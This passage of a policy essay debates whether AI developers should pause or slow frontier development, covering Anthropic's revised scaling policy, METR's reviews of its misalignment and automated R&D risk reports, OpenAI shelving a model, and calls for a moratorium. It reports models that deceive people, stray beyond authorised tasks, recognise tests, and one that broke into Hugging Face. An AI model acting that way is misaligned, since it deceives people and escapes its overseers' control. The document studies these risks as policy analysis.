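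Amodei now thinks some delay is worthwhile. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

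### Stopping alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while the others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

This is possible, but every developer can make the same argument. Suppose ten companies each independently create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year. Any one of them can point out that the other nine already create a risk of 8.6 percent, so stopping alone would reduce the total by less than one percentage point. If all ten reason this way, the total stays at 9.6 percent, although they could remove all of it if they all stopped.

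The best answer is a rule that applies to every developer. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged their safety arguments. Until then, each company has to decide for itself whether to continue, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to believe that its rivals are worse.

### Whether safety measures could make things worse

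In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) offer a stranger objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has three main premises:

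1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, for example one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.

If all three are true, safety measures make the expected outcome worse. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

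An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines. They also think safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, because it requires ever more precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, one brief lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

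Someone could instead reject the second premise and try to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. They answer that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. A third reply is to look beyond the first failure. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, we should save the village even though the town will then be the first place destroyed. They accept this for the terrorist, whose later attacks don't depend on what happens to the village. But an early AI disaster might make a later one less likely.

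That last point is the weakest part of their case. An early AI disaster might not end AI development the way the climber's first fall ends her climb. If companies carried on afterwards, the early victims would have died without making anyone safer. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a small early failure, led OpenAI to slow down but not to stop.

The argument is also stronger against some safety measures than others. A filter that makes a model just safe enough to sell, and so funds a more powerful one, is like the climber's chalk. A rule that nobody may build the next model until they have shown it is safe is more like telling the climber to stay on the ground. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end the danger, while a late one would kill eight billion. Safeguards that delay failure are then worth having only if the chance of the late failure is below one in 800,000. Someone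 who accepts this argument therefore has a reason to want a near-absolute standard, and the people who proposed it mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence.

### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic came close to promising a fixed limit on risk. In 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it replaced the framework with one that also depends on what its competitors do.

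The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely, but it won't commit to meeting all of these recommendations alone. It expects to meet the recommendations on chemical and biological weapons but "cannot make guarantees", because attackers keep adapting. For AI that can automate research, it says no company can guarantee safety by itself.

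Anthropic can now also defend a decision by pointing to marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models would cause anyway. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, must both approve. Anthropic must still report the absolute risk.

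In two situations, the policy commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model, one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't. A fixed limit would matter most when some competitors are careless and close behind, but in that situation Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

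These conditions may soon apply to Anthropic. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. But it would struggle to claim a clear lead while OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability.

### Whether the change was justified

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the February version for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they say they first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably.

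Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have damaged its reputation, and pausing to keep it would have sent governments a strong warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will have less effect. Other companies copied the original policy and may now weaken their own. Williams and Freund also complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

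Anthropic's old promise, however, was weaker than many people thought, because it already depended on what competitors did. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

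Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to claim that its model added little risk. They also welcome the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released. Anthropic hasn't weakened its existing protections.

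Their case for honesty convincingly shows that Anthropic was right to say what it would really do, but not that the resulting risk is acceptable to anyone else. They also say that a company which thinks only collective action will work should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own, and that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

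### What reviewers made of "low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic has failed to notice. The company acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

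Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. An argument that depends on safeguards can fail in this way without anyone knowing.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods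 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited no longer holds once those abilities improve. If Anthropic's next models are much more capable, it will need evidence about how they behave and how well it can control them, which is the kind of evidence METR found weakest.

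The review was also fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review in November, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Readers can't check most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment on this risk.

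### OpenAI holds back a model

A developer can also delay a model because of results from its own tests. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

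In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is some evidence that a company can hold back releases despite competition. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. We don't know whether it would accept a delay of several years while its rivals kept selling new models.

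A failed alignment test can justify holding a model back. But a model may behave well because it recognises the test, so passing can't show that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in 100 million.

### Demands to stop until safety is shown

Some people want development to stop until someone has shown that it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Russell signed it, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

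According to Claims Journal, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

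In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He accepts that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but thinks the right choices can make them very small.

In September he proposed slowing down instead, which he calls "pacing the frontier." Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He models this on the Formula One safety car, which slows drivers in dangerous conditions without ending the race.

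Russell thinks this is the wrong comparison. According to InternetUA, he replied that a new aircraft may enter service only after it has passed every test and the government has certified it, and if that takes more than a year, "so be it". He suggests that under Amodei's plan, AI companies would be like a Boeing that launched a new plane every year and hoped to finish the tests in time. He also noted that he and Amodei partly agree, because Amodei wrote that a model with certain abilities should need certificates showing that it meets safety criteria.

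The table compares what each demand would accept as proof.

| Who | What has to wait | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | AI that could end humanity | A 100 percent guarantee, which he thinks is impossible |
| The 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Public Citizen and others | Development of the most advanced models | Evidence that persuades a court to lift its order |
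| Russell | Launch of a new system | A certificate, with a risk of about one in 100 million a year |
| Amodei | Progress that outruns safety work | Adequate time for safeguards, confirmed by outside evaluators |

The 2025 statement doesn't require zero risk, since scientists could agree that a system was safe enough while still expecting some risk. It doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree or who would count them. It also requires public support, which people could withhold from a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

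The lawsuit leaves the standard to a judge, because California's law on unfair business practices does not set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction. A judge who granted an order would have to decide which models it covered and what evidence would justify lifting it. She would probably rely on the same experts who now disagree.

Russell's test is the most precise, but his comparison with aircraft has a weakness, because an uncertified plane can't leave the hangar by itself. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a certificate required only at launch would have come too late. Developers of AI that can act on its own would need approval before giving it tools and an internet connection, and perhaps before finishing its training. A government would also have to be willing to issue or refuse the certificate. InternetUA reports that President Trump opposes stricter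 AI regulation and has called fears of human extinction "fake".

Amodei's test is easier to meet, but its weak point is the word "adequate". Evaluators with full access could still conclude, as METR did in October, that the risk is probably low but that they can't rule out misalignment. On that evidence, Russell's inspector would have to refuse a certificate. Amodei's evaluators might ask for more time, but his plan would need a rule for what to do if they are still unsure when that time runs out.
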